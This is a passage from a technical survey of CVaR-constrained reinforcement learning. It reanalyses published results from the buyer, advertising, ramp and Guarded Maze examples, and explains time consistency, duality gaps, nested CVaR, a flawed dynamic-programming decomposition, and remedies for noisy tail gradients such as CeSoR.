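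| Method (ε = 0.05, limit 3) | Mean cost | Standard deviation | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 1.065 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 0.060 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 0.121 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 0.607 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, SPSA | 1.326 | 0.322 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
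| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, semi-trajectory | 1.343 | 0.346 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 0.753 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Both unconstrained policies exceed the limit of 3, and all three CVaR-constrained policies meet it. The CVaR constraint raised the mean cost by 70% with policy gradient and by about 20% with the actor-critic methods. The last row shows the weakness of a chance constraint. The chance-constrained policy's VaR of 2.300 is well within the limit, but the mean cost of its worst 5% of episodes is 4.006.

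The learned policies are nevertheless poor. A buyer who accepts the first price pays 1 in every episode, so both the mean and the CVaR of the cost are lower than in any row of the table. (This assumes the buyer never pays more than the cap of 5. The paper's formula instead takes the larger of the price and 5, but then no policy could have a mean below 1.28, and two in the table do.) The problem is also small enough to solve exactly. A rise and a fall in the price cancel, so there are only 231 combinations of time step and price, not the exponential number that Chow and colleagues give as their reason for sampling.

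Buying at price p after k waits costs 2 + 0.95ᵏ(p − 2) in total, so a buyer who waits for the price to reach 2 pays exactly 2 in total, however long it takes. The policy-gradient buyer with the CVaR constraint almost always had a cost of 2, so it may have learned something close to this rule.

For the SPSA buyer, a short calculation is more revealing. The mean of a cost cannot exceed 0.95 × VaR + 0.05 × CVaR. Here that bound is 0.95 × 1.283 + 0.05 × 2.145 = 1.326, the same as the reported mean, so about 95% of episodes must have cost almost exactly 1.283. This is the discounted total of 20 waiting charges with no purchase. The simulation thus seems to have let the buyer reach the deadline without paying for the goods, contrary to the stated rules. (The semi-trajectory figures look similar, but the reported mean of 1.343 is slightly above its bound of 1.336.)

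In this experiment, the constraint had the intended effect on the tail relative to the same algorithm without it, but this comparison provides little evidence about how good the resulting policies are.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh's earlier run of a buyer's problem showed a similar pattern with different numbers. With policy gradient, the constraint lowered CVaR from 2.086 to 1.762 and raised the mean from 0.878 to 1.113. With the SPSA actor-critic, it lowered CVaR from 2.648 to 2.387, but the probability of exceeding the limit rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.1%, which a CVaR constraint does not rule out.

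### Slack in the constraint

The CVaRs of 2.000 and 2.208 are well below the limit of 3, although the buyer would accept more risk in exchange for a lower mean. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to local optimality and note that other constrained algorithms have the same problem.

The multiplier λ keeps falling while CVaR is below the limit, so a run that has truly converged with slack has λ = 0. The constraint then has no influence, and the policy must be a local minimum of the mean cost alone. For policy gradient, that local minimum has a mean cost of 1.997, although the same algorithm reached 1.177 without the constraint.

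A plausible reason is that the gradient of a Boltzmann policy almost vanishes when an action's probability is close to 0 or 1. A large λ early in training can push the policy into such a region, where it hardly changes even after λ falls again. The update of ν also contains the factor λ, so ν stops following the VaR when λ reaches zero.

Slack in the CVaR constraint is safe but lowers performance. Chow and colleagues suggest mixing the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one until CVaR reaches the limit, although randomising between policies can raise CVaR above the weighted average of their individual CVaRs, as in the earlier coin toss.

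### The advertising experiment

Chow and colleagues also trained policies to choose advertisements for visitors to a website, using a simulator built from a large company's data. The simulator represents each user with 31 numbers, and the agent picks one of four classes of advertisement at each of 15 visits. The return is the discounted number of clicks, and the constraint requires an average of at least 0.12 clicks among the worst-performing users.

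| Method | Mean clicks | Standard deviation | Reported tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.396 | 1.898 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 0.914 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 2.778 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.137 |

Both constrained policies meet the limit but get fewer clicks overall. The reported tail averages cannot be averages over the worst 5% of users, although the paper's formula implies that they are. With a discount factor of 0.98, a click is worth at least 0.75, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at most 38% of users click. The worst 5% therefore never click, and their average is 0, not the reported 0.126.

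The figures do fit an average over the worst 95%. In the unconstrained actor-critic row, for example, at least 95% of users would never click and the rest would click about 12 times each. So the two ways of writing the level seem to have been mixed up in the experiment. If so, the constraint spread clicks over more users but did not protect an extreme tail.

### Other algorithms from the same period

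Borkar and Jain had already studied decision problems with a CVaR constraint in a 2010 conference paper. The journal version, *Risk-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2014), gives an offline iterative method and sketches a two-timescale learning variant, with a proof that it converges to the optimal constrained policy, a stronger result than local optimality. However, Prashanth (2014) objected in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* that the method needs a strong separability condition on the cost and a fixed horizon.

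Prashanth's own algorithm drops both conditions, for problems in which every episode eventually reaches a terminal state. It uses separate costs for the objective and the constraint, as Chow and colleagues later did. Chow and Ghavamzadeh had used a single cost for both. The algorithm runs on four timescales, updating the VaR estimate fastest, followed by a running estimate of CVaR, the policy, and the multiplier. The VaR update does not contain λ, so it still works when the constraint is slack.

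A second version replaces the two fastest timescales with averages over a batch of episodes. The batches have to grow during training because a fixed batch size leaves the estimates biased. Chow and colleagues avoid this requirement by holding ν fixed within each iteration, which makes their gradient estimates unbiased for any N.

Prashanth also proposed importance sampling, which generates high-cost episodes more often than they naturally occur and reweights them to correct for this. The standard formula requires the probabilities of whole episodes, which the agent does not know, so Prashanth substituted the policy's action probabilities and left open whether the algorithm still converges. The paper reports no experiments.

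### A gradient for every coherent measure

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, extended the policy gradient from CVaR to the whole coherent class. They started from the dual form, in which an imaginary adversary chooses the worst permitted distribution Q. Let w(τ) be the factor by which the adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of trajectory τ. The gradient is then

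∇ρ(Z) = E[ w(τ) (Z − κ) ∇log p(τ; θ) ] − correction

Here κ is the Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the adversary's probabilities sum to 1. The correction accounts for any other limits on Q that change with θ. The formula can hold the adversary's weights fixed while θ changes because, at the adversary's optimum, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the risk. This is also why ν could stay fixed earlier.

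For CVaR, the weights are 1/ε above the VaR and zero below it, κ is the VaR, and the correction disappears:

∇CVaR_ε(Z) = (1/ε) × E[ (Z − VaR)⁺ ∇log p(τ; θ) ]

This is the tail part of Chow and colleagues' gradient with ν set to the VaR. Episodes whose cost equals the VaR contribute nothing, so the gradient does not depend on how the adversary splits the probability mass there. Tamar and colleagues write the result as an average over the episodes above the VaR, which is correct only if those episodes have total probability ε. In the three-outcome example, their total probability is 0.02 instead of 0.05, so the average would be 2.5 times too large.

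When a risk measure has no simple formula for the weights, the algorithm samples N episodes, treats them as the only possible outcomes, and solves the adversary's problem on that sample. This problem is a convex program whose size grows linearly with N, and its solution gives the weights and multipliers for the gradient. Tamar and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, under conditions that CVaR and the other spectral measures satisfy. They used the gradient to minimise a risk measure, but λ times the same gradient can serve as the constraint term in the gradient of a Lagrangian.

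Their small experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. An agent picks one of three assets. The first has normally distributed returns with mean 1, and the second has more variable normal returns with mean 4. The third has Pareto returns with mean 3, which never fall below 1 but have infinite variance.

- An agent that maximised the mean learned to choose the second asset.
- An agent that subtracted the semideviation, which counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean, chose the third.
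- An agent that subtracted the standard deviation chose the first, because the third asset's occasional huge gains count as risk.

The last choice is hard to defend because, for any target return, the third asset is at least as likely as the first to exceed it.

Tamar and colleagues also derived an actor-critic method for risk measures that are applied again at every step. It has to sample several possible next states from each state it visits, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

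Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, called the general method complicated because each risk measure has its own constrained optimisation problem. They trained a neural network, the risk critic, to predict the average of a chosen function of the gap between an episode's return and the mean return. The designer can pick almost any function, including non-convex ones.

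Their example is a gambler who bets one dollar at a time and is ruined at zero. The variance of the outcome is low when the gambler is nearly broke and high when ruin is impossible within the period considered, so a limit on variance would penalise the safer position. The approach is simpler than solving a convex program, but it loses the guarantees of coherent risk measures. It also does not directly cover CVaR, whose threshold is the VaR rather than the mean.

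Newer work has reused the formulation more than the algorithms. McCarthy and colleagues use the same kind of CVaR constraint, and the mean-cost methods that Spoor and colleagues tested adjust the multiplier in much the same way.

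## A two-step decision: CVaR limits over time and under randomised policies

The algorithms in the previous section limit the CVaR of a whole episode's cost, calculated before the episode begins. This limit can give a different result when the agent reapplies it partway through the episode or chooses between two policies at random. Two small examples show this, both with ε = 0.2 and ℓ = 5.

### A plan that meets the limit at the start and breaks it on arrival

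A delivery robot finds its usual corridor blocked on half of its trips. It can then take a steep ramp, where it falls with probability 0.2. A fall has a cost of 10. If the robot doesn't fall, or if the corridor is open, the cost is 0.

Before the trip, the probability of a fall is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The worst 20% of trips are therefore the 10% with a fall and another 10% that cost nothing:

CVaR = (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.2 = 5

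The plan just meets the limit. When the robot reaches the ramp, a fall has probability 0.2 and accounts for the whole tail, so the CVaR is 10, twice the limit. The ramp is no more dangerous than before, and the CVaR has risen only because the robot has learned that the corridor is blocked on this trip.

Suppose the robot can also take a detour that always has a cost of 6. Before the trip, the ramp has the lower CVaR, 5 against 6, but once the robot reaches the ramp, the detour does, 6 against 10. A robot that minimises CVaR therefore plans to take the ramp but takes the detour when it gets there. If the robot instead applies the limit of 5 afresh at the ramp, it has no permitted action.

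A policy is time consistent if it is optimal at the start and remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened by then. Riedel (2004), in *Dynamic coherent risk measures*, adopted a similar axiom, which requires that judgements of risk at different times do not contradict each other. CVaR does not satisfy this axiom, but the mean does, because lowering the mean cost in one state, with the others unchanged, can only lower the mean cost of the whole plan.

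Whether this is a defect depends on what the limit is for. An operator who counts accidents over all trips can reasonably accept the ramp, since only one trip in ten ends in a fall. Someone standing at the bottom of the ramp cares about the one-in-five chance of a fall when the robot takes it. If the designer wants the operator's limit, the robot has to keep to its original plan. The budget-extended state makes it do so by carrying forward the threshold ν chosen at the start. With ν = 0, the mean excess on arrival is 2 for the ramp and 6 for the detour, so the robot still prefers the ramp.

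Time consistency also depends on which risk measure the agent uses later. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* shows that for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later measures that make it time consistent. Because these measures are tailored to the policy, the result mainly suggests that time consistency alone is a weak test, and is less useful for designing a risk limit.

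### A coin flip between two permitted policies

In the second example, a steady policy always costs 5, and a gambling policy costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Each has a CVaR of 5. Suppose the agent flips a fair coin before each episode to decide which to follow. The cost is then 10 with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.45, so

CVaR = (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.2 = 6.25

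The agent breaks the limit by randomising between two policies that both meet it. The CVaR is above 5 for every mixture of the two, and peaks at 7.22 when the agent picks the steady policy with probability 1/9.

The environment could also flip the coin, sending the agent either to a state with a guaranteed cost of 5 or to a state with the gamble. The agent would then meet the limit in whichever state it reached, but the plan as a whole would break it. This is the reverse of the ramp example, so meeting the limit at the start does not imply meeting it on arrival, or vice versa.

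If the agent could carry out half of each policy within the same episode, as an investor can split money between two assets, the CVaR would not rise. The cost would be 7.5 with probability 0.1 and 2.5 otherwise, and the CVaR would still be 5. CVaR is convex in the random cost but concave in its distribution. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that VaR is neither convex nor concave in the distribution.

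The concavity follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which writes CVaR as the minimum of F(ν) over all thresholds ν. For a fixed ν, F(ν) is an expectation, so its value for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of its values for each policy. CVaR is therefore a minimum of functions that are linear in the mixture weight, which makes it concave. A mixture's CVaR can exceed the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs because the mixture has to use one threshold for both policies, even when their best thresholds differ.

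| Threshold ν | F, steady policy | F, gambling policy | F, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |

Concavity also makes CVaR sensitive to rare extreme costs. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* uses concavity to prove that mixing in an arbitrarily small probability of very costly behaviour can raise CVaR by any amount, and treats this as a statistical weakness. One false reading in the cost data can raise the CVaR estimate as much as a real extreme cost.

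### Randomisation and the Lagrange multiplier

Randomising between policies causes no such trouble when the limit is on the mean cost, and the Lagrangian method relies on it. Suppose a cautious policy has a main cost of 10 and a safety cost of 0, and a risky policy has a main cost of 0 and a safety cost of 10. If the mean safety cost may not exceed 5, the agent does best by flipping a fair coin to choose between them, which gives a mean main cost of 5. With a multiplier of λ = 1, the main cost plus λ times (safety cost − 5) is also 5 for both policies, so the Lagrangian gives the right answer.

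Now suppose the limit of 5 applies to CVaR instead of the mean. If the agent picks the risky policy with probability q, the CVaR is 50q for q up to 0.2. The limit permits q = 0.1 at most, so the lowest possible main cost is 9. The Lagrangian still gives 5, because the two pure policies have CVaRs of 0 and 10, the same values as their means. The difference of 4 is a duality gap, which means that no multiplier λ makes the best permitted policy minimise the Lagrangian.

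During training, this makes the learner switch between the two policies. When λ is below 1, the risky policy has the better Lagrangian value, and choosing it raises λ. When λ is above 1, the cautious policy does, and choosing it lowers λ. Averaging over the iterations gives the fair coin, which solves the problem if the limit is on the mean. If the limit is on CVaR, however, the same average has a CVaR of 10.

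One remedy is to fix ν first. With ν = 0, the CVaR limit becomes E[Z] ≤ 1, an ordinary limit on the mean, and the Lagrangian correctly gives 9 at λ = 0.2. The designer can solve the problem for several fixed values of ν and keep the best result. Duality results also exist for limits on the risk of each step.

The example also shows that an agent with a CVaR limit may need to randomise. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit is the cautious one, which has a main cost of 10, while a randomised policy achieves 9. Chow and colleagues report that the CVaR-constrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy, but this example shows that cannot be true in general. An agent that only minimises CVaR never needs to randomise, since by concavity a mixture of policies is no better than the best of them.

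### Mixing a risky and a cautious policy to meet the limit

The buyer's cautious policy from the previous section has a CVaR of 2.000, below the limit of 3. Chow and colleagues propose using up this slack by mixing in the risk-neutral policy, and they base this proposal on the convexity of the mean and CVaR.

That reason is wrong if the buyer chooses between the policies at random, but the proposal still works. Let q be the share of episodes in which the buyer follows the risk-neutral policy. As q goes from 0 to 1, the CVaR moves continuously from 2.000 to 4.464, so it equals 3 for some q in between. The mean cost falls linearly from 1.997 to 1.177, so that mixture costs less on average than the cautious policy.

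CVaR is concave in q, so it lies on or above the straight line between the two CVaRs. That line reaches the limit of 3 at q = 0.41, so 0.41 is an upper bound on the share the buyer can safely use. The buyer would meet the limit at 0.41 only if CVaR were linear up to that point. If CVaR were convex in q, the buyer could safely use at least that share.

The published figures also give a lower bound on the right share. The cautious policy's cost almost never exceeds 2. The risk-neutral policy's cost has a mean of 1.177 and a standard deviation of 1.065, so its average excess over 2 is at most 0.26, whatever the distribution. With ε = 0.05 and ν = 2, F is therefore at most 2 + 5.2q, which stays below 3 up to q = 0.19. The right share is thus between 19% and 41%, and the mean cost falls from 1.84 to 1.66 over that range.

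The method needs one policy strictly inside the limit. The steady and gambling policies are both exactly at the limit, and no mixture of them is permitted. The buyer also has to choose a policy once per episode, because averaging the two sets of parameters θ, or switching at every step, produces a different policy that may cost more on average than either original.

### Nested CVaR

An agent can avoid changing its mind if it applies CVaR again at every step. With c(s, a) as the cost of action a in state s, and s′ as the next state, the risk of being in state s is

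V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + CVaR_ε[V(s′)] }

This is ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, with CVaR in place of the mean. Ruszczyński and Shapiro proposed such nested measures for multistage planning in 2006, and Ruszczyński extended them to Markov decision processes in 2010. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the general recursive form, which builds the risk of a whole sequence of costs from one-step risk measures.

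In the ramp example, the nested measure gives the ramp a risk of 10 and the detour a risk of 6, both before the trip and on arrival. The robot plans to take the detour and then takes it. Working backwards always yields a consistent policy, but other policies may have the same risk at the start. For example, the robot could incur an unnecessary cost of 1 whenever the corridor is open, and its nested CVaR would still be 6, because the tail contains only blocked trips.

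Nested CVaR can be far more cautious than static CVaR, which is computed once over the whole episode. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.2. The mean total is 2, and the static CVaR at ε = 0.2 is 3.8. The nested CVaR is 10, the total when every step incurs its cost, which happens about once in ten million episodes.

The dual form explains the difference. For a static CVaR, the imaginary adversary may make any whole episode at most five times as likely. For a nested CVaR, it may make any outcome at each step up to five times as likely. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) calls the nested measure "very conservative" because the worst can happen each time.

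However, nested CVaR can be less strict than static CVaR. When the environment flips the coin between the steady cost and the gamble, both states have a CVaR of 5, so the nested CVaR is 5 while the static CVaR is 6.25. A nested limit is therefore not a safe approximation of a static limit at the same ε.

A nested value is also hard to interpret, because it depends on when the agent learns about the cost. If a single step determines whether a cost of 10 occurs, with probability 0.04, the nested CVaR is 2. If the cost requires two mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.2, the nested CVaR is 10, although the distribution of the total cost is the same. An operator therefore cannot compute the nested value from a list of episode costs, or interpret it as the mean cost over some share of episodes. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* cites results that, among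 coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the cost, only the mean and the worst case equal a nested composition of such measures. The entropic risk measure with a constant β also equals a nested composition, but it is not coherent.

A designer can lower the nested measure by using a larger tail fraction at each step. In the ten-step example, a fraction of about 0.53 lowers it to 3.8. The right fraction depends on the number of steps and the hazards in each, so to find it the designer would have to compute the static CVaR anyway.

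### Splitting the tail fraction between steps

Static CVaR also has a step-by-step form, in which the tail fraction changes along the way. Half of the robot's trips reach the ramp. If the worst 20% of all trips are among them, they make up 40% of the trips that reach the ramp. At a tail fraction of 0.4, the ramp has a CVaR of 0.2 × 10 / 0.4 = 5, the same as the CVaR calculated before the trip.

Pflug and Pichler proved the general rule, which Chow, Tamar and co-authors used for planning. For a fixed policy,

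CVaR_ε(Z) = max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{εξ(s′)}(Z | s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/ε, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. A state with a factor of ξ continues with a tail fraction of εξ, which leaves the adversary a factor of at most 1/(εξ) for the rest of the episode. The product over the whole episode therefore never exceeds 1/ε.

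Chow, Tamar and colleagues added the current tail fraction y to the state and let the agent choose the best action at each step:

V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ × max over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }

The tail fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a program can store V at a modest number of values of y and interpolate between them. The running cost, which the budget-extended state tracks, has no fixed range. They tested the method on route planning over a grid with thousands of states. They also claimed that a single run finds the globally optimal policy for every tail fraction and starting state. Many later algorithms built on this result.

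### The error in the planning version

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the optimality claim is false. The decomposition correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but it can fail when the agent uses it to optimise its actions, however finely the program divides the range of y.

Their counterexample uses rewards, so a higher CVaR is better and the adversary tries to lower it. The tail fraction is 0.5, and the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it can pass, for a reward of 0, or bet, which wins 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4.

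- If the agent passes, the worst half of the episodes all have a reward of 0, so the CVaR is 0.
- If the agent bets, the worst half consists of 20% of episodes at −50 and 30% at 10, so the CVaR is −14.

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the dynamic program returns 4. Let w be the probability that the adversary gives to state 1, which in this example is also the tail fraction there. Against an agent that passes, the adversary's best choice is w = 1, which lowers the mean reward to 0. But in the dynamic program, the agent acts after the adversary chooses w. At w = 1 the agent would bet, because CVaR at a tail fraction of 1 is the ordinary mean, which is 40 for the bet. The adversary therefore does best with w = 0.6, where betting and passing are both worth 0 in state 1, and the value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

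A real agent follows one policy, and the tail of that policy's rewards then determines the CVaR. The program reverses this order by choosing w first and then a policy that can depend on w, which in general changes the answer.

This error is dangerous when CVaR is a constraint, because the program can only overestimate the optimal CVaR. If the designer required a CVaR of at least 2 in this example, the program would report success although no policy meets the requirement.

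Betting and passing tie at w = 0.6, so the program could still return the right policy here. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) analyses another example from Hau and co-authors, with three actions, in which the program returns the wrong policy. At an initial tail fraction of 0.5, it chooses the second action although the third is best. The true worst case for this policy requires a tail fraction of 1 in the state where the agent decides, but at that fraction the policy would choose the first action. The program therefore never evaluates the second action under its own worst case. The decomposition works for policies that ignore the tail fraction because they cannot cause this conflict.

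Godbout and Durand also refute the claim that one policy can be optimal for every tail fraction. In the same example, the optimal plans for initial fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the decision with a fraction of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current fraction therefore cannot be optimal for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk that matters.

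Hau and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition does find the optimal policy for VaR, because splitting the tail fraction is then a maximisation, like choosing the policy, and two maximisations can be done in either order. For CVaR, methods that track the running total remain correct. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* still describes whole-episode policy gradients as the common practical approach, usually with policies that see only the current state.

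## A maze with a guard: noisy CVaR gradients and their remedies

The Guarded Maze is a small navigation task with a short, risky route to the goal and a longer, safe one. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) uses it to show why policy gradients for CVaR often fail. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The agent therefore loses 6.4 points on average to the guard when it crosses the zone, less than it would lose to the extra steps of the long route.

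The short route is therefore best on average, but not in the worst 5% of episodes, where the payment averages 76. An agent trained on the mean score took the short route and scored 4 on average, but −63 over its worst 5%. An agent that learned the long route scored 2 on average and −7 over its worst 5%. An agent that wanders without meeting the guard or reaching the goal scores −32 every time. Over the worst 5%, wandering scores better than the short route but much worse than the long one.

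The agent here must maximise the mean of its worst scores. If Z is the negative of the score, this is the same as minimising CVaR_ε(Z), with no separate constraint. A CVaR-constrained agent uses the same tail gradient, multiplied by λ.

### Learning from the worst episodes

The standard estimator of this gradient comes from *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*. The algorithm runs N episodes, ranks them by cost, and takes the cost V of the episode in place εN as its estimate of the VaR. It then computes

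(1/(εN)) × sum over the worst εN episodes of (Z − V) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

and moves θ in the opposite direction. All other episodes are ignored. Greenberg and colleagues ran 400 episodes per update with ε = 0.05, so 20 episodes were in the tail. The 20th has a weight of zero because its own cost is V, which leaves 19. With 20 episodes or fewer per update, the single tail episode would set V and the estimate would always be zero.

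Subtracting V is essential. When estimating the gradient of the mean, any constant baseline leaves the estimate unbiased, because ∇log p averages to zero over all episodes. It does not average to zero over the tail alone, and subtracting the VaR corrects for the way the tail's boundary moves with θ. Suppose the cost is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. Raising θ by 1 raises the CVaR by 1, so the true slope is 1. Without the subtraction, the estimator averages 1 + 0.80θ, which is −3 at θ = −5 and so has the wrong sign.

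Because V is itself an estimate, the gradient is biased, and the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The convergence proof therefore requires the number of episodes per update to grow without limit, though it can grow very slowly, for example as (log i)⁴ at update i.

### The cost of discarding most episodes

The estimator is noisy because tail episodes are rare and each has a large weight, 1/ε. Suppose the tail terms, before this weighting, have mean m and mean square 2m². With ε = 0.05, each randomly sampled episode contributes a variance of 2m²/0.05 − m² = 39m². If the agent could sample tail episodes directly, the variance would be 2m² − m² = m². A standard error of 10% of the gradient would therefore take 3,900 ordinary episodes or 100 tail episodes.

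Greenberg and colleagues proved that sampling directly from the tail cuts the variance by at least a factor of 1/ε if the VaR estimate is accurate. The variance problem gets worse as ε falls, and constraints with very small ε need separate treatment.

Importance sampling approximates direct tail sampling by making bad outcomes more common in a simulator and reweighting the episodes. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* tested this on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once. At ε = 0.01 and 200 games per update, the tail contains two games, one of which sets the threshold. Importance sampling made training converge more than twice as fast. The method requires a simulator whose transition probabilities the designer can change.

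### When the worst outcomes are all equal

More episodes reduce the noise but do not help with the other failure in the maze. Suppose a share β > ε of episodes all have the same cost, and no episode has a higher one. Every tail episode then has Z = V, so every term in the estimator is zero. The true gradient is also zero, because a small improvement in the policy leaves the worst ε share as bad as before. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", since the episodes that went well never enter the update.

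An update can differ from zero only if, by luck, fewer than εN episodes fall in the flat part of the distribution. Greenberg and colleagues bound the probability that this happens at least once in n updates:

P(any non-zero update) ≤ n × exp(−2N(β − ε)²)

With ε = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, an average of about 100 episodes per batch fall in the flat part, and the agent can escape only if a batch has fewer than 20. The probability of drawing such a batch even once in a million updates is below one in ten million. A larger N lowers this bound further, making escape even less likely.

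In the maze, the agent first took the short route in about 70% of episodes and the long route in about 10%. It soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50%. Long-route episodes were never among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of most batches consisted entirely of episodes that scored −32. By the 30th update, about 90% of all episodes had this score. The final agent stayed away from both the guard and the goal. The optimiser's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, did not get the agent out of this behaviour.

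*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* assumes a continuous distribution of scores. It suggests adding a little noise to discrete scores, but considers the issue unimportant in practice because no problem appeared in Tetris. In the maze, such noise would only replace a zero gradient with one about as small as the noise.

### A flat tail under a CVaR limit

*Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* calls the extension from an objective to a constraint straightforward. But in constrained algorithms such as Prashanth's, the noise in the tail term grows in proportion to λ, so it is largest after the constraint has been violated for a long time.

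A flat tail may stop the constraint from working, though the agent can still learn because the main objective has a gradient. Suppose Z is 1 if a robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 0.5. The CVaR is the accident probability p divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, so the limit requires p ≤ 0.025. If p is 0.2, the worst 5% of episodes all contain an accident, and lowering p to 0.19 leaves the CVaR at 1. The multiplier λ keeps rising, but it multiplies a gradient of zero, so the robot keeps pursuing its reward. In Chow and colleagues' algorithm, the threshold ν fluctuates around the VaR, so the penalty would be tiny instead of exactly zero.

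Holding ν at 0 solves the problem in this example. The Rockafellar–Uryasev constraint becomes E[Z]/0.05 ≤ 0.5, which also requires p ≤ 0.025, but its gradient is nonzero at p = 0.2. When costs come in several sizes, a fixed ν may make the constraint stricter than necessary, but never too lenient.

### Gradual risk aversion and harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues' own remedy, CeSoR, combines two changes. The first, soft risk, starts training at a tail fraction of 1, which uses every episode, and lowers it linearly to ε over the first 80% of training, so early updates include successful episodes. In the maze, the fraction reached 0.05 after 200 of the 250 updates.

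The second change is to practise under harder conditions, which the algorithm finds with the cross-entropy method. In the maze, the conditions are the probability that a guard is present and the mean payment. Each update has four steps:

1. The algorithm runs 20% of the episodes under the original conditions and 80% under the current, harder ones.
2. It picks out the worst episodes, usually at least a fifth of the batch.
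3. It resets the guard probability and mean payment to their weighted averages in those episodes.
4. It updates the policy, weighting each episode by how likely its conditions were originally, relative to how likely they are now.

For example, if the guard probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and one without a guard has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The agent meets the guard four times as often, but the total weight of these encounters is the same on average.

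| Method in the Guarded Maze | Mean score | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CVaR-based distributional method | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

The distributional method also failed, even though it learns the whole distribution of future scores instead of following the tail gradient, so the failure is not limited to policy gradients. Neither half of CeSoR was enough by itself. With only soft risk, the agent learned the short route because the mean favours it early in training. The tail was still flat when the agent trained on harder conditions without soft risk.

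Greenberg and colleagues explain that soft risk lets the agent see good strategies while the harder conditions keep it cautious. But exact weights would cancel the effect of the harder conditions on average. The algorithm limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which may account for part of the caution. If the mean payment has also doubled to 64, an episode with a payment of 100 should have a weight of 0.10 but gets 0.20, so it counts twice as much as it should.

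CeSoR also did well on two larger problems at ε = 0.01. In a driving game, the car ahead brakes hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR lowered the mean cost of the worst 1% by 28%, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse than ignoring risk. In the other problem, the agent must rent enough servers for a website whose traffic suddenly doubles about once every 72 episodes. The standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers running. CeSoR normally kept five and added more when needed, which cut the cost of the worst 1% by a further 17% and the mean cost by 33%.

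The method assumes the designer can control at least some of the conditions that make episodes hard. If so, the designer can also use the sampling with a constrained agent, because it changes only which episodes the agent runs and how it weights them. The designer would have to identify hard conditions by the safety cost and also apply the weights to the reward gradient, which could make that gradient noisier. Soft risk is less suitable if safety matters during training, because the agent would start under a limit on the mean and might exceed the CVaR limit for a long time.

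### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Many tasks call for caution only in some places. A driver on an empty motorway, for instance, can simply follow the road. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build this idea into the policy:

π(a | s) = w(s) π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) πⁿ(a | s)

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of following π′ in state s. The standard CVaR gradient trains π′ and w on the worst episodes, while a separate algorithm trains πⁿ on stored data from all episodes. Since πⁿ often reaches the goal, fewer episodes end with the same low score, so the tail is no longer flat.

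In a simplified maze, the safe and risky routes required different actions only near the start. After training, w was high there and low elsewhere, as intended. The designer does not need to control the environment, but the approach depends on the cautious and risk-neutral policies agreeing in most states.

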